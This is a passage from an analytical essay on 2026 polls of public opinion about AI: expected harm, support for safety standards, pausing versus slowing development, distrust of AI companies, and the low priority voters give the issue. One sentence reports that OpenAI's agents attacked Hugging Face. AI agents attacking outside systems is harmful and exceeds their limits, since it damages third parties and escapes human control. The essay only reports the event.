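Asking the same question before and after the warnings gives better evidence, and the one available series shows no rise in expected harm. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September the figure was 53 percent. Fear of extinction could still have risen, because people could come to see AI as a greater threat to humanity without expecting it to do more harm in their own daily lives.

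Even a clear rise between two polls wouldn't show that Coxon's resignation caused it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, and President Trump dismissed the danger on 11 September. News reports that week also gave more details of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A poll taken after these events can measure at most their combined effect, plus that of any existing trend.

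A poll already under way when the story broke could give better evidence about the cause. If interviews ran from 5 to 11 September, researchers could compare people who answered before the resignation with people who answered after it. Most slow trends would have little effect over so short a period. The researchers would have to check that the two groups were similar in other ways, since people who answer on the first day of a survey often differ from those who need reminders.

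In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity believed what they were saying, while 26 percent thought the leaders were marketing their products.

### Safety rules, slowing and stopping

Support for regulation passes the wording test more clearly than any other view in these polls.

- In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.
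- In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75 percent wanted AI to be more regulated and 4 percent wanted it to be less regulated.
- In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

Random answers alone can't produce a result as lopsided as Quinnipiac's. If people without an opinion had split evenly, at most 9 percent of the sample opposed the standards at random and another 9 percent supported them at random. That would leave at least 77 percent who really supported them. The real figure could be lower, because people without an opinion may prefer to say yes to anything called a safety standard.

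Asking people to choose between policies reduces this problem. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. The institute favours strict rules and picked the alternatives, but pollsters who don't advocate for such rules have found similar results.

Views on pausing AI depend much more on wording. Besides the Quinnipiac and Politico polls, the table includes one from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, and one from Data for Progress, as reported by Common Dreams.

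| Poll | What people chose or judged | Support for stopping or pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including slowing down | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause, or continued development for its benefits | 48% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI until rules exist and ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds |

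The news doesn't explain these differences. Common Dreams published the Data for Progress result within about a day of Coxon's resignation, so most of the interviews probably took place before the resignation. Quinnipiac published its much lower figure three weeks later, after the warnings had been widely reported.

The range of choices is a better explanation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and another 30 percent wanted them to stop, for a total of 77 percent. If slowing isn't an option, many of those 47 percent may choose a pause over carrying on as before. Data for Progress also asked about a bill that promised guardrails, which people like for their own sake. Its result therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of Americans would choose to stop AI if slowing it down were also an option.

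Americans probably prefer slowing AI development to stopping it, though this is less certain than their support for rules. A CBS News poll, like Quinnipiac's, found that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. Both polls are from the same month, so they can't show whether the preference lasts. Repeating Quinnipiac's question in 2027 with the same four options would show this.

Many people also think AI is moving too fast, though estimates of how many vary. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters held this view in mid-September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults later that month, in which 64 percent said development was too fast and 8 percent said it was too slow.

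### Both useful and dangerous

People who call AI dangerous usually see benefits in it too. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked Americans to rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately. About 85.6 percent called it at least somewhat risky, and 75.0 percent called it at least somewhat beneficial. The share who gave both answers must therefore be at least

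85.6 + 75.0 − 100 = 60.6 percent.

A question that makes people choose between harm and good hides those who see both in AI. The Wisconsin figures differed little by party, and Eom and colleagues found similar trends in their 2022 survey. The view that AI does both therefore seems durable, although opinion has shifted towards harm in the YouGov, Pew and Quinnipiac series.

Distrust of AI companies also appears in answers to many different questions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, companies came fourth among the bodies that people thought should decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that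 three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. No long series of polls asks about self-regulation in the same words each time.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey on AI, morality and sentience (AIMS). People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions, while those who saw more risk or trusted the government more were more inclined to. We would expect this pattern if people meant what they told pollsters, but not if they answered at random. The analysis covers only one year, so it can't show whether the same people would answer the same way later.

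### Support that costs nothing

A sceptic could doubt that these majorities mean much, because respondents give up nothing by saying yes to safety standards. Quinnipiac's question did mention slower development, but most people wouldn't notice a delay in the next AI model. A rule that raised their bills or delayed a new medicine might be less popular.

Some questions do mention a drawback. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers the same September poll that Labow describes. About 8 in 10 adults in that poll considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half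 said the same of competing with China. These answers suggest that people would accept a drawback for the country, but they don't show what anyone would personally give up.

Agreement also weakens when questions become more specific. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 31 percent supported blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40 percent opposed it, and 30 percent weren't sure, whereas only 11 percent had been unsure whether AI needed more regulation. Fox found little agreement on who should regulate AI, and CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found widespread doubt that the government would do the job well. People seem settled in wanting rules, but much less settled on which rules and who should write them.

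The sceptic's best evidence is AI's low rank among public issues. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. Another result from the same poll is more striking. Of the 27 percent who thought AI extinction likely, almost all were among the 25 percent of voters who believed this but did not list AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2 percent who believed it and did list AI, so the shares giving AI priority were roughly

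- among people who thought extinction likely: 2 / 27 ≈ 7 percent
- among everyone else: 4 / 73 ≈ 5 percent.

Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority. Few people act on the belief either. SmarterArticles cites a march of about 300 people through London on 28 February 2026, which its organisers called the largest AI safety protest ever held. The blog post also points out that AI wasn't among the 16 problems in Gallup's March 2026 survey of Americans' worries, but this is weaker evidence because respondents couldn't choose a problem that Gallup had left off the list.

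AI's low salience is consistent with Seismic's 2025 survey of five countries, but it may not last. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they gave little indication of how much it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. An AI disaster could similarly make people vote on an opinion they already hold. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, which suggests that politicians could gain votes by supporting them. But the question mentioned only AI, and candidates in an election differ on many issues.

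Pollsters could test the sceptical view directly by asking randomly assigned groups whether they support independent safety standards for AI companies. One group would see only the question. The others would first read that the standards would add $5 or $20 a month to the cost of the AI tools they use, or delay new medical uses of AI by a year. If support fell from 86 percent to 75, the sceptical view would be largely wrong. If it fell to 40, most of the current support would depend on the standards having no such drawbacks.
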